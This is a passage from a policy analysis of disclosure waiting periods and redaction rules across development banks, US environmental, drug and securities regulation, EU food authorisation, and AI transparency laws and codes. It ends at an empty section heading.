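The European and African banks have adopted new safeguard policies since the dates shown, so anyone who needs their exact periods should check the newer texts.

The usual period for a private project in the top category is 60 days. The US Treasury made the argument for a shorter private period in the 1990s, when it said of the IFC that company deals move faster. AIIB gave governments the short period too. The United States isn't a member of AIIB, so no American director sits on its board and the 120-day voting condition has no effect there.

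The date a project started also matters, because banks rarely apply a new policy to projects already under way. AIIB's *Environmental and Social Framework* web page has four versions of the policy, from 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the one that applies depends on when a project entered the bank's pipeline. Someone who reads only the latest version might hold an older project to the wrong deadline.

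### The Asian Development Bank's 120 days

The Asian Development Bank (ADB) has had a 120-day disclosure period since the 1990s. In May 2020, its evaluation department recommended revising the bank's 2009 safeguard policy, which covered loans to both governments and companies. While rewriting the policy, the bank suggested in consultation slides cutting the period to 60 days. Civil society groups opposed the cut.

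ADB's *Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), which management prepared for the board that October, helps explain why a cut might have appealed to the bank. Two aims of the rewrite were to align ADB's requirements with those of other development banks and to make its own procedures more efficient. ADB argued that common requirements would reduce transaction costs, and it reported that borrowing governments and private clients in particular had asked for closer alignment. A borrower that took money from both ADB and AIIB would have had one 60-day deadline instead of two different ones.

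I think the case for keeping 120 days was stronger.

A shorter period hurts the slowest readers most, such as villagers who need someone to translate a technical report before they can respond. ADB would also have lost American votes with a shorter period, as the IFC already did with its 60 days.

The framework that took effect in January 2026 keeps the 120-day disclosure period for High Risk projects. It also allows some assessments to be completed after board approval, which weakens the requirement considerably. If a resettlement plan is published after the vote, the people it would move have no time to review it beforehand, no matter how long the main assessment was public.

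It will take a while to see how the new rules work in practice. ADB's proposed transition terms keep the 2009 policy in force for any project whose concept note the bank approved before the new framework took effect. Large loans take a long time to prepare, so many projects that reach the board in 2026 probably still come under the 2009 policy.

ADB disclosed the framework itself well in advance. It posted a first draft on its website in September 2023 and a revised draft in September 2024, and published the final paper before the board considered it.

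### Meeting the deadline without informing anyone

A bank can shorten a disclosure period by putting the project in a lower category. At AIIB, moving a project from Category A to Category B cuts the period from 60 days to 30. The World Bank has to publish drafts before appraisal whatever the class, so the main incentive to choose a lower class there is less study for the borrower and less supervision for staff. Staff can also change the class during appraisal. A manager must approve any move into or out of the two higher classes, but the project's specialist can decide alone to move a project between Moderate and Low Risk.

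Disclosure periods also achieve little when a loan goes through a local bank or fund that chooses its projects later. For most such loans, AIIB publishes only an overview of the intermediary's environmental policy and management system. As a partial remedy, according to AIIB's *ESF Fact Sheet*, AIIB reviews every Category A subproject itself and requires the environmental documents to be public 60 calendar days before the subproject is final. Such a rule would have closed part of the gap that Sanford and Fletcher found in El Salvador and Honduras.

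Other kinds of loan have no fixed number of days. When AIIB pays a government for achieving agreed results, the deadline for publication is the start of appraisal, although the bank excludes all Category A activities from these loans. When it lends to support climate policy reforms, it only has to publish a summary of its environmental analysis "in a timely manner".

Like ADB, the World Bank can let a borrower prepare some studies and mitigation plans after the board approves a project. A specialist proposes the delay, and for the two higher classes a manager must agree. The bank must then disclose what it has postponed and, where possible, the reasons, the cost and who will do the work. Delay is sometimes justified, since a borrower can't write a detailed resettlement plan for a road before engineers have fixed the route. But before the vote the public sees a description of the study instead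 of its findings, which arrive after the board has committed the money.

A disclosure period can also be nearly useless if the document is published in the wrong place or language. World Bank staff must ask the borrower to provide information in an accessible place and in a form and language that affected people understand. The procedure sets no separate date for a translation, so an English draft could go online well before affected people receive the local-language version.

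AIIB's managers can change the deadline itself. In exceptional circumstances they may choose a longer or shorter period, and they may defer publication for legal reasons or because a deal is commercially sensitive. They must report these decisions to the board. AIIB also publishes figures on its own punctuality, which show how the exceptions work. For the third quarter of 2025, AIIB gave the number of days between the first environmental document and approval for these Category A and B projects:

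| Project | Category | Government-backed | First document published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antalya–Alanya motorway, Türkiye | A | No | 74 days before approval |
| Maharashtra renewable energy, India | B | Yes | 73 days before |
| Sampur–Kappalthurai power transmission, Sri Lanka | B | Yes | 63 days before |
| Energy programme, Rwanda | B | Yes | 37 days before |
| Georgia Healthcare Group | B | No | 82 days after |
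| Electric vehicle finance, India | B | No | 117 days after |

Four of the six projects were on time, some by a wide margin. The two late ones were both loans without government backing. This fits the claim that long disclosure periods are harder to meet in private deals, but six projects are too few to show much.

AIIB counted only one of the two as late. It did not count the Georgian company's document, which appeared almost three months after approval, because the bank's investment committee had allowed the company to defer publication on grounds of commercial sensitivity. AIIB also did not count a loan to a private credit fund, even though the fund's environmental information came out 66 days after approval, because loans to funds have no fixed deadline.

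AIIB was stricter about the Indian loan. It recorded a delay because the document was not on its own website, although it had been on a co-financier's since April 2025. This follows from AIIB's framework, under which its deadlines and language requirements still apply when a project uses another lender's environmental policy. This standard is tougher than the one the US Treasury applied in 1992.

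Overall, AIIB reported that it published 35 of 43 project items on time that quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported 26 of 28, with one environmental document late. These figures combine environmental documents with project summaries and approval papers. They include only the first environmental document for each project, so a resettlement plan published months after the main assessment would not appear in them.

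### Complaining about a breach

People who believe a bank has broken its own rules can complain to a body independent of the project's staff. At the World Bank this is the Inspection Panel, which the board created in 1993. Two or more people in the project area can ask it to investigate whether the bank's failure to follow its policies has harmed them or is likely to. If the board approves an investigation, the panel reports its findings to the board, and management proposes a plan to put things right. The IFC's equivalent, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, can mediate between a community and a company or investigate the IFC's own conduct, but neither it nor the panel can cancel a loan.

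One of the panel's best-known cases was about a project's category. In 1999 the World Bank was preparing a poverty project in western China that would have moved nearly 58,000 people to a Mongol and Tibetan autonomous prefecture in Qinghai province. Staff had put it in Category B. The board approved the loan in June 1999 but held back the money for the Qinghai part until the panel had investigated. In 2000 the panel found that the project belonged in Category A. The directors did not accept management's plan for further work. China then withdrew its request and said it would pay for the resettlement itself, so the complaint couldn't guarantee a better assessment for the people living there.

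AIIB also has a complaints body, the Project-affected People's Mechanism. People can turn to it when neither the project's own grievance process nor the bank's management has resolved their concerns. According to sharing4good's *AIIB new accountability mechanism policy launches* (2026), a critical account, the mechanism had received 24 complaints and accepted none, although the bank had invested over $70 billion in 364 projects. People had taken another 51 complaints about AIIB projects to its co-financiers. This imbalance may be partly due to AIIB's rules, which let it rely on a co-financier's complaints body when a project runs under the co-financier's policy. But the rules can't explain why the mechanism accepted none of its 24. AIIB reviewed the mechanism in 2024 and 2025, and the new policy also drew widespread criticism.

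Complaints about missed deadlines are also hard to win. The Inspection Panel requires a link between the breach and actual or likely harm, and complainants would have difficulty proving what people would have said, or what the bank would have changed, if a document had come out two months earlier. When AIIB published the Indian document 117 days after approval, the remedy it announced was more staff training on the disclosure requirements.

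## Waiting periods in environmental review, food safety, drug review and share offerings

The bodies that hear complaints about development banks can criticise a loan but can't cancel it. Courts can cancel many government decisions, and that changes how officials treat a waiting period. US environmental review, EU approval of genetically modified food, US drug review and US share offerings all combine early publication with some access to a court. The share offering rules protect investors and don't concern safety, but they set an unusually exact waiting period, and a company that sells too early may have to return investors' money.

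### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for any "major" federal action that significantly affects the quality of the human environment. Such actions include granting a permit to a private company. If the agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. NEPA doesn't require any particular result, so an agency can approve a harmful project as long as it has considered the harm.

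The waiting periods came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an advisory body in the White House, issued in 1978, not from the act itself. An agency had to publish a draft statement and take comments for at least 45 days. It could not decide until 90 days after the notice of the draft or 30 days after the notice of the final statement, whichever came later. If the draft notice appeared on 1 March and the final one on 1 June, the agency could decide on 1 July at the earliest. A year or more often separated the two documents, so the 30-day wait usually determined the earliest decision date.

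The regulations also required the agency to respond to substantive comments in the final statement, either by changing its analysis or by explaining why it had not.

These regulations were based on an executive order that President Carter signed in 1977. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) concluded that it no longer had authority to maintain binding regulations. The regulations lapsed on 11 April 2025, and CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. In 1989, CEQ's chairman had asked a Senate subcommittee for statutory authority because rules based on an executive order were always open to challenge. Congress wrote parts of the regulations into the act in 2023, but not the waiting periods.

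The act still requires agencies to prepare the statements, study feasible alternatives and use reliable data. Beyond that, each agency's own procedures are now the main operating rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Many departments rewrote theirs in the summer of 2025, and the Interior Department's new handbook lets its bureaus decide whether to publish a draft for comment. CEQ issued guidance and a template that September, but *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that the guidance isn't binding. The time the public gets to read a statement therefore now depends on which agency is deciding.

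The withdrawal's own comment period came too late for arguments about the regulations' value to change the outcome, because the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) held that it had no choice about withdrawing them. CEQ took comments for 30 days and published detailed replies. It received about 108,000 submissions, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique. Some commenters complained that the rule took effect only 15 days after comments closed. CEQ replied that the change was neither technical nor complex, and that the number of comments showed people had had enough time.

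No agency enforces NEPA, so opponents of a project sue, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a court to set aside an unlawful agency decision. In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had approved it after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court struck down the approval, partly because it found that the Board had not examined closely enough the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other.

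All eight justices who took part sided with the Board, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Five of them joined the majority opinion, and Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) quotes its one-word summary of judicial review under NEPA, "Deference". Under that opinion, an agency doesn't have to study other projects that are separate in time and place from the one it is approving, and courts should accept its reasonable choices about how much detail to include.

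The Court also weakened the remedy for a flawed environmental impact statement. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court no longer has to cancel a project's approval because of the flaws, even if the agency must do more analysis. Under the majority's reasoning, a judge should ask whether the agency might have refused the project if the statement had been better.

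Courts' deference to agencies matters less for a waiting period than for the contents of a document, because checking whether 30 days have passed doesn't take the judgement needed to decide how deeply to study a refinery. If an agency's own procedures still include a waiting period, a plaintiff could probably prove a breach quite easily. Getting the approval cancelled would be harder, because the agency could say it would have made the same decision a few weeks later.

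### Genetically modified food in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) has a much clearer trigger for food authorisation, because officials don't have to decide first whether the risk is significant. Nobody may place a genetically modified food on the market without authorisation, and that includes holding it for sale or giving it away.

The company sends its application and supporting studies to a national authority, which passes them to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA tries to give its opinion within six months, but this period is extended when it asks the company for more information. It then publishes the opinion without the confidential parts, and anyone may send comments to the European Commission within 30 days. IFST's *New public consultation on Maize MON 87403* announced one of these comment periods, for a maize meant for food,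 feed, import and processing.

The Commission has three months from receiving EFSA's opinion to submit a draft decision to a committee of the member states. If it receives the opinion on 1 March and EFSA publishes it on 15 March, comments close on 14 April and the draft is due by 1 June. The Commission then has about seven weeks to consider the comments. That is a reasonable amount of time, but the regulation doesn't guarantee it, because it doesn't expressly require the Commission to wait for the 30-day comment period to end before submitting the draft.

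The duty to answer is also limited. The Commission must explain itself if its draft departs from EFSA's opinion, but the article on authorisation does not require it to give the public a similar explanation. If a toxicologist writes that EFSA overlooked a study, the Commission can disagree without replying.

The public gets an independent assessor's opinion on the product, which is more useful to most readers than a seller's account of its own tests. But the scientific argument is largely over by the time the opinion is published. Amendments that took effect in March 2021 partly address this by having EFSA publish the company's studies while it is still assessing them.

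A company that sells without authorisation faces penalties under national law. If the Commission breaks the procedure, the EU courts can annul the authorisation, but most members of the public have no standing to sue. Environmental groups can ask the Commission to review its own decision and then challenge its reply in court. The German group Testbiotech did this over the authorisations of three soybeans, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had wrongly refused to consider the group's health arguments. The Commission had to reconsider the request, but the authorisations stayed in force.

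### Drug review in the United States

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before deciding, the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to review the application. The committee discusses it in public and often votes. GAO notes that members of the public can speak during parts of these meetings. The committee's advice isn't binding, and the FDA doesn't have to answer each speaker.

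The committee works from briefing papers, which usually include one set from the company and another from the FDA's own reviewers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires agencies to make such papers available to the public but sets no deadline. *Food Chemical News*, a newsletter, sued in 1991 after officials refused to give its reporter two draft reports before an advisory committee's meeting. The D.C. Circuit held in *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992) that the papers must be available before or on the day of the meeting "whenever practicable". It reasoned that people can't present their views, or even follow the discussion, without them. By the time it ruled, that committee had published its final report and disbanded.

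A rule that allows publication on the day of the meeting hardly creates a waiting period. In January 1999 the campaign group Public Citizen sued the FDA for earlier access. The docket for *Public Citizen Heal. v. FDA* (1999), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows that the two sides settled that part of the case in July and September, and that a drug maker and the industry's trade association joined the suit on the FDA's side. Public Citizen's *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web* (2001) describes the result as a promise of 24 hours' notice, which the FDA usually kept. The group was pleased when the FDA posted the papers for a May 2001 meeting on a blood pressure drug eight days ahead.

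The current period dates from the FDA's 2008 guidance, *Advisory Committee Meetings*, in which the agency said it intended to post the papers at least two full business days before the day of the meeting. This doubled the earlier lead time, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Aims To Up Transparency By Making Panel Materials Public Sooner*. The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else. The agency's current statement repeats the two-day period but adds that if the FDA can't post the papers before an on-site meeting, it will make them available at the meeting. In its *Comments at the FDA’s Public Meeting*, Public Citizen has since asked for five to seven business days.

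There is a reasonable argument against a much longer waiting period. The FDA tells a company about the meeting roughly 55 business days ahead, and in that time the company must write and submit its papers and work with officials to remove trade secrets. The FDA also worries that papers finished too early will miss issues that emerge later. These constraints could justify limiting the period to a week or two, but they don't really explain why the public should get two days when the company gets about 55.

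Traders can use so short a period more easily than outside experts can. On Wednesday 23 September 2026, a panel was due to discuss a blood test from the company Grail that looks for signs of many cancers. The FDA posted papers that raised no major problems with the test's accuracy or safety, although its staff asked whether "early detection" was a fair description after a British study failed to show a clear drop in late-stage diagnoses. Asianet Newsable's *GRAL Stock Clocks Best Day In Over 1.5 Years* reported that Grail's shares rose 34% on the Monday before the meeting. An outside statistician would have had a harder time checking the British result and preparing a statement in two days.

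The condition that triggers publication is a bigger weakness than the length of the waiting period. For most drugs the FDA decides whether to call an advisory committee meeting, and without a meeting there are no briefing papers to publish. Since 2007 the FDA has had to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or give its reasons for not doing so, but giving reasons is easy. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied the committees, found that about half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010 and only 6% in 2021, according to AJMC. He also found that the FDA approved a drug against a committee's advice about once a year.

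KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that in September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said he wanted to "get away" from panels on individual drugs because they weren't needed. The National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* counts 14 committee meetings that year. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, and BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* describes the return as limited. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members.

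During the lull the FDA also consulted "expert panels" that it did not set up as advisory committees. Daval and his colleague Aaron Kesselheim questioned whether that was lawful, RAPS reported, because an agency that seeks advice from an outside group generally has to announce the meeting, open it and publish the documents. With fewer committee meetings, the public lost the papers that would have been published for them, though there is no sign that the FDA cut back to avoid publishing them. Officials called the meetings redundant, and analysts pointed to the time they took.

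### Share offerings in the United States

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, accounts and risks. In 2012 Congress let smaller companies send drafts confidentially, so they could deal with the SEC's questions, or drop the plan, without their competitors finding out. In return, they had to file publicly at least 21 days before the road show, the series of meetings at which managers pitch the shares to investors. Congress cut the period to 15 days in 2015, and in 2017 the SEC's staff extended confidential review to larger companies on the same condition.

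If a company files publicly on 1 March, the road show can start on 16 March. The company can't sell the shares until the SEC declares the registration effective, usually after the road show. In the meantime, anyone can read the filing, including journalists, short sellers and former employees. The company has no duty to answer them, although in practice it must satisfy the SEC's staff.

If a company sells shares too early, the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers return them within a year and get the purchase price back with interest. Buyers don't have to prove that the company misled anyone or that the breach caused their loss, so if the share price has fallen, every buyer has a reason to return the shares. The SEC can also delay the offering, seek penalties or go to court.

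This right covers illegal offers and sales, and breaking the 15-day condition may not make an offer illegal. A general road show before the public filing would be an illegal offer. A road show on the tenth day after filing would break the terms of confidential review, but it is less clear that buyers could demand their money back. Few companies would risk this, because the SEC could refuse to let the offering proceed.

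In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company sold its shares. Google denied that the interview broke the law, but added it to the prospectus and warned investors that the company might have to buy shares back if a court disagreed.

### What the threat of a court changes

If a document was late, a development bank lost only the American vote, so a borrower in a hurry could accept missing the deadline. But a court can overturn the decision itself, and even a small chance of that is expensive for a large project. Suppose a successful lawsuit would stop a railway for 18 months, costing its owner $2 million a month, or $36 million in total. If another study cuts the chance of losing from 15% to 10%, it saves $1.8 million on average, so the owner should be willing to pay up to that amount for it, even if no reader needs it.

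Who can complain also matters. Only the Treasury could apply the 120-day rule, and it was sometimes lenient with the banks. A county or campaign group with standing to sue has no reason to be lenient. It may only want to stop the project and not care about the missing document, but the agency still has to get the document right.

Courts produce more reliable compliance than a lost vote does, but they also produce longer documents. In a passage of *Seven County* that the Council on Environmental Quality quotes, the Supreme Court complains that "litigation-averse agencies" take ever more time over ever longer statements. By the White House's count, final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged over 600 pages, and reviews that ended between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Lawsuits don't account for all of that, because large projects are complicated and agencies are often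 short of staff. Agencies win most NEPA cases, but they don't know which ones they will lose, so they prepare every statement as if it might end up in court.

An agency can also spend years in court before it wins. The Surface Transportation Board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, lost in the appeals court in 2023 and won in the Supreme Court in May 2025. That was nearly three and a half years after the approval, far longer than any waiting period in the old regulations.

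Lawsuits can also make documents shorter, which is not always an improvement. After Public Citizen sued over the briefing papers, the public got them sooner, but they contained less. An FDA official told an industry audience that the agency would ask its committees narrower questions so that it could give them less material from drug applications. *Public Citizen/FDA Settlement Will Speed Access To Advisory Committee Info*, an article in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, reported this as a response to the suit.

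Most of the burden comes from lawsuits about whether a document is good enough. An agency can always think of another effect that a judge might expect it to have studied, so it never knows when to stop. With a deadline, the agency can use a dated web page to prove that it published 30 days early, and it gains nothing by adding another 500 pages. A law could therefore let courts enforce the date strictly and leave the quality of the document mostly to the agency, though an agency that faced no challenge on quality could publish something thin and on time. American law avoids that problem in share offerings by also making companies liable for false statements in the document. As a result, companies list many risks in a prospectus, including many remote ones.

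The table compares the four regimes. For environmental review it gives the day counts of the withdrawn regulations, since agencies now set their own.

| | Environmental review (US) | Genetically modified food (EU) | Drug advisory committees (US) | First share offerings (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major federal action with significant environmental effects | Placing the food on the market | FDA decides to call a committee meeting | Public offering after confidential SEC review |
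| Document | Impact statement by the deciding agency | Safety opinion by EFSA | Briefing papers by the FDA and the company | Registration statement by the company |
| Period | Until 2025: 45 days for comments; decision at least 90 days after the draft and 30 after the final statement | 30 days for comments; Commission's draft decision due within three months of receiving the opinion | Two full business days, under nonbinding guidance | 15 days before the road show |
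| Duty to answer the public | Until 2025: reply to substantive comments; now depends on the agency | None in the authorisation procedure; Commission must explain departures from EFSA's opinion | None; the public may speak at the meeting | None; the company deals with the SEC's comments |
| Remedy for breach | Court may set the decision aside, less readily since *Seven County* | Court may annul the authorisation, but few people can sue; national penalties for unauthorised sale | Court may order release of the papers | Buyers can get their money back after an illegal offer or sale; SEC may delay the offering or seek penalties |

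## What may be withheld from the published document

Almost every disclosure rule allows some information to be left out of the published document, usually because it is commercially secret, was supplied in confidence, would expose internal debate, or could help someone cause harm. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to check. Most readers of a dam assessment don't need the contractor's prices, but an AI safety evaluation is much harder to judge without its test questions.

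### Commercial secrets

Under the American voting rule, the only stated ground for withholding is proprietary information. The U.S. Code allows the summary for affected groups to appear "with proprietary information redacted", but it doesn't define the term or specify who decides what counts. It also doesn't require anyone to mark the gaps, so a reader can't tell whether a missing cost estimate was redacted or the assessors never made one.

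A neighbouring section of the code requires American directors to press the banks to give affected groups, early in a loan's preparation, "full documentary information" on its design and likely harm. So Congress wanted the directors to argue for full disclosure but accepted a summary as the minimum for a yes vote.

Commercial redactions probably do the most damage to the analysis of alternatives, which often depends on cost. If a sponsor rejects a smaller dam as unprofitable but removes the electricity price from the assessment, outsiders cannot check whether the sponsor was right. The sponsor could instead state that the smaller dam would lose money at any price below 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. An economist could then compare that figure with prices elsewhere, and the contract price would stay secret.

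It also helps if the person who decides on redactions doesn't benefit from them. Under the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Directive on Access to Information* (2024), the bank's independent evaluation department checks its own reports for commercially confidential material, and the chief evaluator is responsible for what the published version contains.

### Documents that belong to someone else

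Under its *Policy Framework*, the World Bank publishes any information it holds unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception covers information that governments or other parties supplied in confidence. The Bank Information Center's *Accessing Information from the World Bank* (2026) explains that the World Bank can release this information only with the supplier's consent, so a borrower can veto the release of documents about its own project.

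The Global Transparency Initiative (2009), a network of campaign groups, objected to the veto in the draft policy and asked for exceptions based on specific harms. Someone would then have to explain what damage publication would do, whereas a veto lets the borrower refuse without explanation. The Centre for Law and Democracy made the same complaint about the EBRD's draft in its *Observations on the Draft Access to Information Policy*, before that bank revised its policy in 2024. The EBRD (2024) describes the final exceptions as narrower and guided by potential harm.

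An early World Bank appeal shows how confusing these exceptions can be. *World Bank Appeals Board Issues First Decisions* (2013) reports that the bank refused a request because the borrower had supplied the information in confidence. An internal committee upheld the refusal. It had found two of the borrower's documents, which it considered of limited relevance, and said it couldn't release them without the borrower's written consent. The appeals board faulted this reasoning because it didn't matter whether the documents answered the requester's question.

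The committee had also cited the exception for deliberation, although the bank's original reason was confidentiality. The choice of exception would matter under the current appeal rules, because a requester can argue that the public interest outweighs the exception for deliberation but not the exception for confidences.

A lender can avoid much of this trouble by making consent a condition of considering the loan. The World Bank in effect does this when it requires the borrower's draft assessment to be public before appraisal. The veto may still apply to supporting studies that the borrower hands over separately.

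For AI, the third party is often an outside evaluator, and control over its own findings can protect it from the developer. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page describes the EU's Code of Practice as a way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to give any available reports by outside evaluators to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, while letting the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. An evaluator could then publish a result the developer dislikes. But the Code also preserves existing confidentiality obligations, so a developer might be able to prevent publication through the evaluator's contract.

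### Internal deliberation

The World Bank's exception for deliberation covers emails, drafts and internal memos. According to Fromageau, safeguarding the deliberative process is one of the five guiding principles of the Bank's policy. The usual reason is that staff write more frankly when they don't expect outsiders to read their drafts. The Global Transparency Initiative accepted that some protection was legitimate but thought the draft policy made this protection nearly absolute.

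The public mainly loses the record of disagreement. If a specialist thought a dam belonged in a higher risk category and was overruled, outsiders may never find out. The damage is worse when a bank uses the exception to withhold facts as well as advice. Jason Weiner complained that the IFC did this with finished analyses. A hydrologist's measurements of a river are still facts after managers discuss them in a meeting. A bank could publish the measurements with a short summary of the main disagreements that leaves out names.

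Delayed release is another possible substitute. The World Bank's *AI Interpretations* (AI stands for access to information) says that some documents become public after 20 years. These can include deliberative and financial information, but not material under the other exceptions. The news agency UNB reported that the Asian Development Bank also releases some records after 20 years, including historical financial information about countries. These releases are useful to historians, but they come years after the dam has started running.

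The EBRD moves faster, releasing the minutes of board meetings when the deliberation ends. It also publishes drafts of its country strategies for 45 days and gives the directors a summary of the public's comments before they approve the final text. Officials of the country concerned see the draft before the public does, so the frankest passages may already have been removed. Still, the bank evidently manages to write drafts knowing that outsiders will read them.

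### Information that would help someone cause harm

Unlike commercial secrecy, which protects the company, withholding information for security and safety protects other people, so the company's consent can't make publication safe. The World Bank has an exception for security and safety, but the problem is much more serious for frontier AI because of the risk of misuse.

A summary is a poor substitute for the withheld details because it often leaves out the evidence for the most important claim. If a developer says that its model can't give meaningful help with a biological attack, readers need to know how hard the tests were and how hard the testers tried to elicit that help, but those details may be dangerous to publish. It is usually better to let vetted reviewers see the evidence without making it public.

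This ground for withholding is also easy to abuse, because a finding can be both dangerous and embarrassing, and a reader who sees only a blacked-out passage can't tell which reason mattered more. Giving a reason for the redaction helps a little. A note such as "We removed 12 test questions because they describe laboratory methods" shows the reader what is missing and how much, and gives a vetted reviewer a specific claim to check.

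### How the clauses compare

Two of the AI texts, both from 2025, set out when a developer may redact. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report on each new model. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would similarly require developers to publish system cards.

| | What the public gets | What may stay out | Must anyone explain the gaps? | Who has the full version |
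|---|---|---|---|---|
| US development-bank statute | Assessment or comprehensive summary | Proprietary information | No | The bank's directors |
| World Bank policy | Anything outside the exceptions | Ten kinds of information, and others in exceptional circumstances | A requester can appeal | The bank |
| SB 53 | Transparency report; large developers must summarise their risk assessments | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duty | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer, which must keep it for five years |
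| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the report, "as necessary" | Detail beyond the summary | The developer owes the AI Office the full report | The AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |
| Anthropic's proposal | System card | Trade secrets, confidential business information, threats to public safety or the model's security | Yes, briefly | The developer |

SB 53 allows only redactions that are "necessary" for one of its listed purposes. Anthropic's proposal lets companies redact trade secrets and confidential business information without meeting such a test, and confidential business information could include much that isn't a trade secret. Anthropic's accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), mentions only safety and security as reasons to redact a system card.

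The proposal requires a developer to identify and justify "redactions or omissions", while SB 53 refers only to redactions. This may be the most important difference between the two texts. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would rule out some omissions but probably not all.

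The EU Code gives the regulator far more information than the public. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies must publish summaries with high-level descriptions of the risk results and safeguards, but the Code itself calls for publication only "as necessary". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that build products on a model should normally receive the documentation they need within 14 days, while publishing it is only recommended.

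California also requires confidential reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them.

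The World Bank gives readers the clearest way to challenge a decision to withhold information. Its *Appeals* page lists two grounds for appeal. A requester who says the bank broke its own policy can appeal first to an internal committee and then to a board of outside experts. A requester who argues that the public interest should override an exception can appeal only to the committee, and only for administrative, deliberative and some financial information. The committee's decision is also final when the bank withholds something it would normally publish.

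These appeals are too slow for many disclosure periods. The committee tries to decide within 45 working days, or 63 calendar days. If a bank with a similar procedure gave the public 60 days, someone who appealed on the first day might not get an answer until after the vote. A successful appeal only gets the requester the information. The Centre for Law and Democracy had complained that the EBRD's draft policy offered no independent appeal. The final policy has overrides for its exceptions, according to the EBRD's *Access to Information Policy* page, and the directive refers to an appeals panel.

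### What to share before and during training

An AI developer has to make some of these choices before it has a model to test. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. They made an exception for information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

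Belfield (2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*) thinks the paperwork for sharing information would be a small burden because the companies already have the information.

The testing plan, which covers who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks, is the easiest part to publish. Belfield sees little commercial reason to keep it secret, since companies put such information in their system cards after training anyway. Announcing it early would let outsiders check later whether the testers got the time the company had promised. Security is harder. Belfield would have the company state publicly that its protections meet its commitments, but give the details, such as how it vets staff, only to a government.

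Belfield leaves most of the other items to a weighing of costs and benefits:

- **Training dates** would help evaluators, schools and job centres prepare. They would also help competitors, who might change their own release plans.
- **Computing power** shows whether a model will cross a legal threshold, but it also gives rivals an idea of its cost and performance.
- **Training data** can indicate risk, for example if it includes biological sequences. Companies regard their datasets as valuable, and critics allege that openness could also expose copyrighted material.
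- **The location of the computers** might attract attackers. Belfield doubts that companies can keep it secret for long, because satellite data often reveal a site's power supply.

His best argument for openness is that outsiders could check whether the computing power, the length of training and the amount of data roughly fit the capabilities the company predicts. If a company plans an enormous training run and predicts a modest model, people should ask why. But this check requires all the numbers, so if the company publishes only its prediction and gives the rest to a government, only that government can notice a mismatch.

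Competition law doesn't seem to be a good reason to withhold information. Belfield argues that publishing sensitive information, or giving it to a government, shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, though sharing it privately with a few chosen competitors could.

### Why the date matters

A disclosure period moves publication to the time when secrecy is most valuable. If a competitor learns a release date two months ahead, it can release its own model sooner or cut its prices. After the release, the date is public and anyone with access can measure much of what the model can do. The full report under the EU Code includes a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. That description would be very useful to a rival at the start of the six months and much less useful two years later.

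A published description of a weakness in a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. After that, the description mostly helps other developers, provided their models don't have the same weakness.

Readers who get information after a release can't use it to influence that release, so delayed publication suits facts that reviewers can do without, such as the cost of training. An unfixed weakness may be a good reason to postpone the release, so someone outside the company needs to know about it immediately, even if the public has to wait. Some biological information may never be safe to publish.

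### A biological-risk evaluation for three audiences

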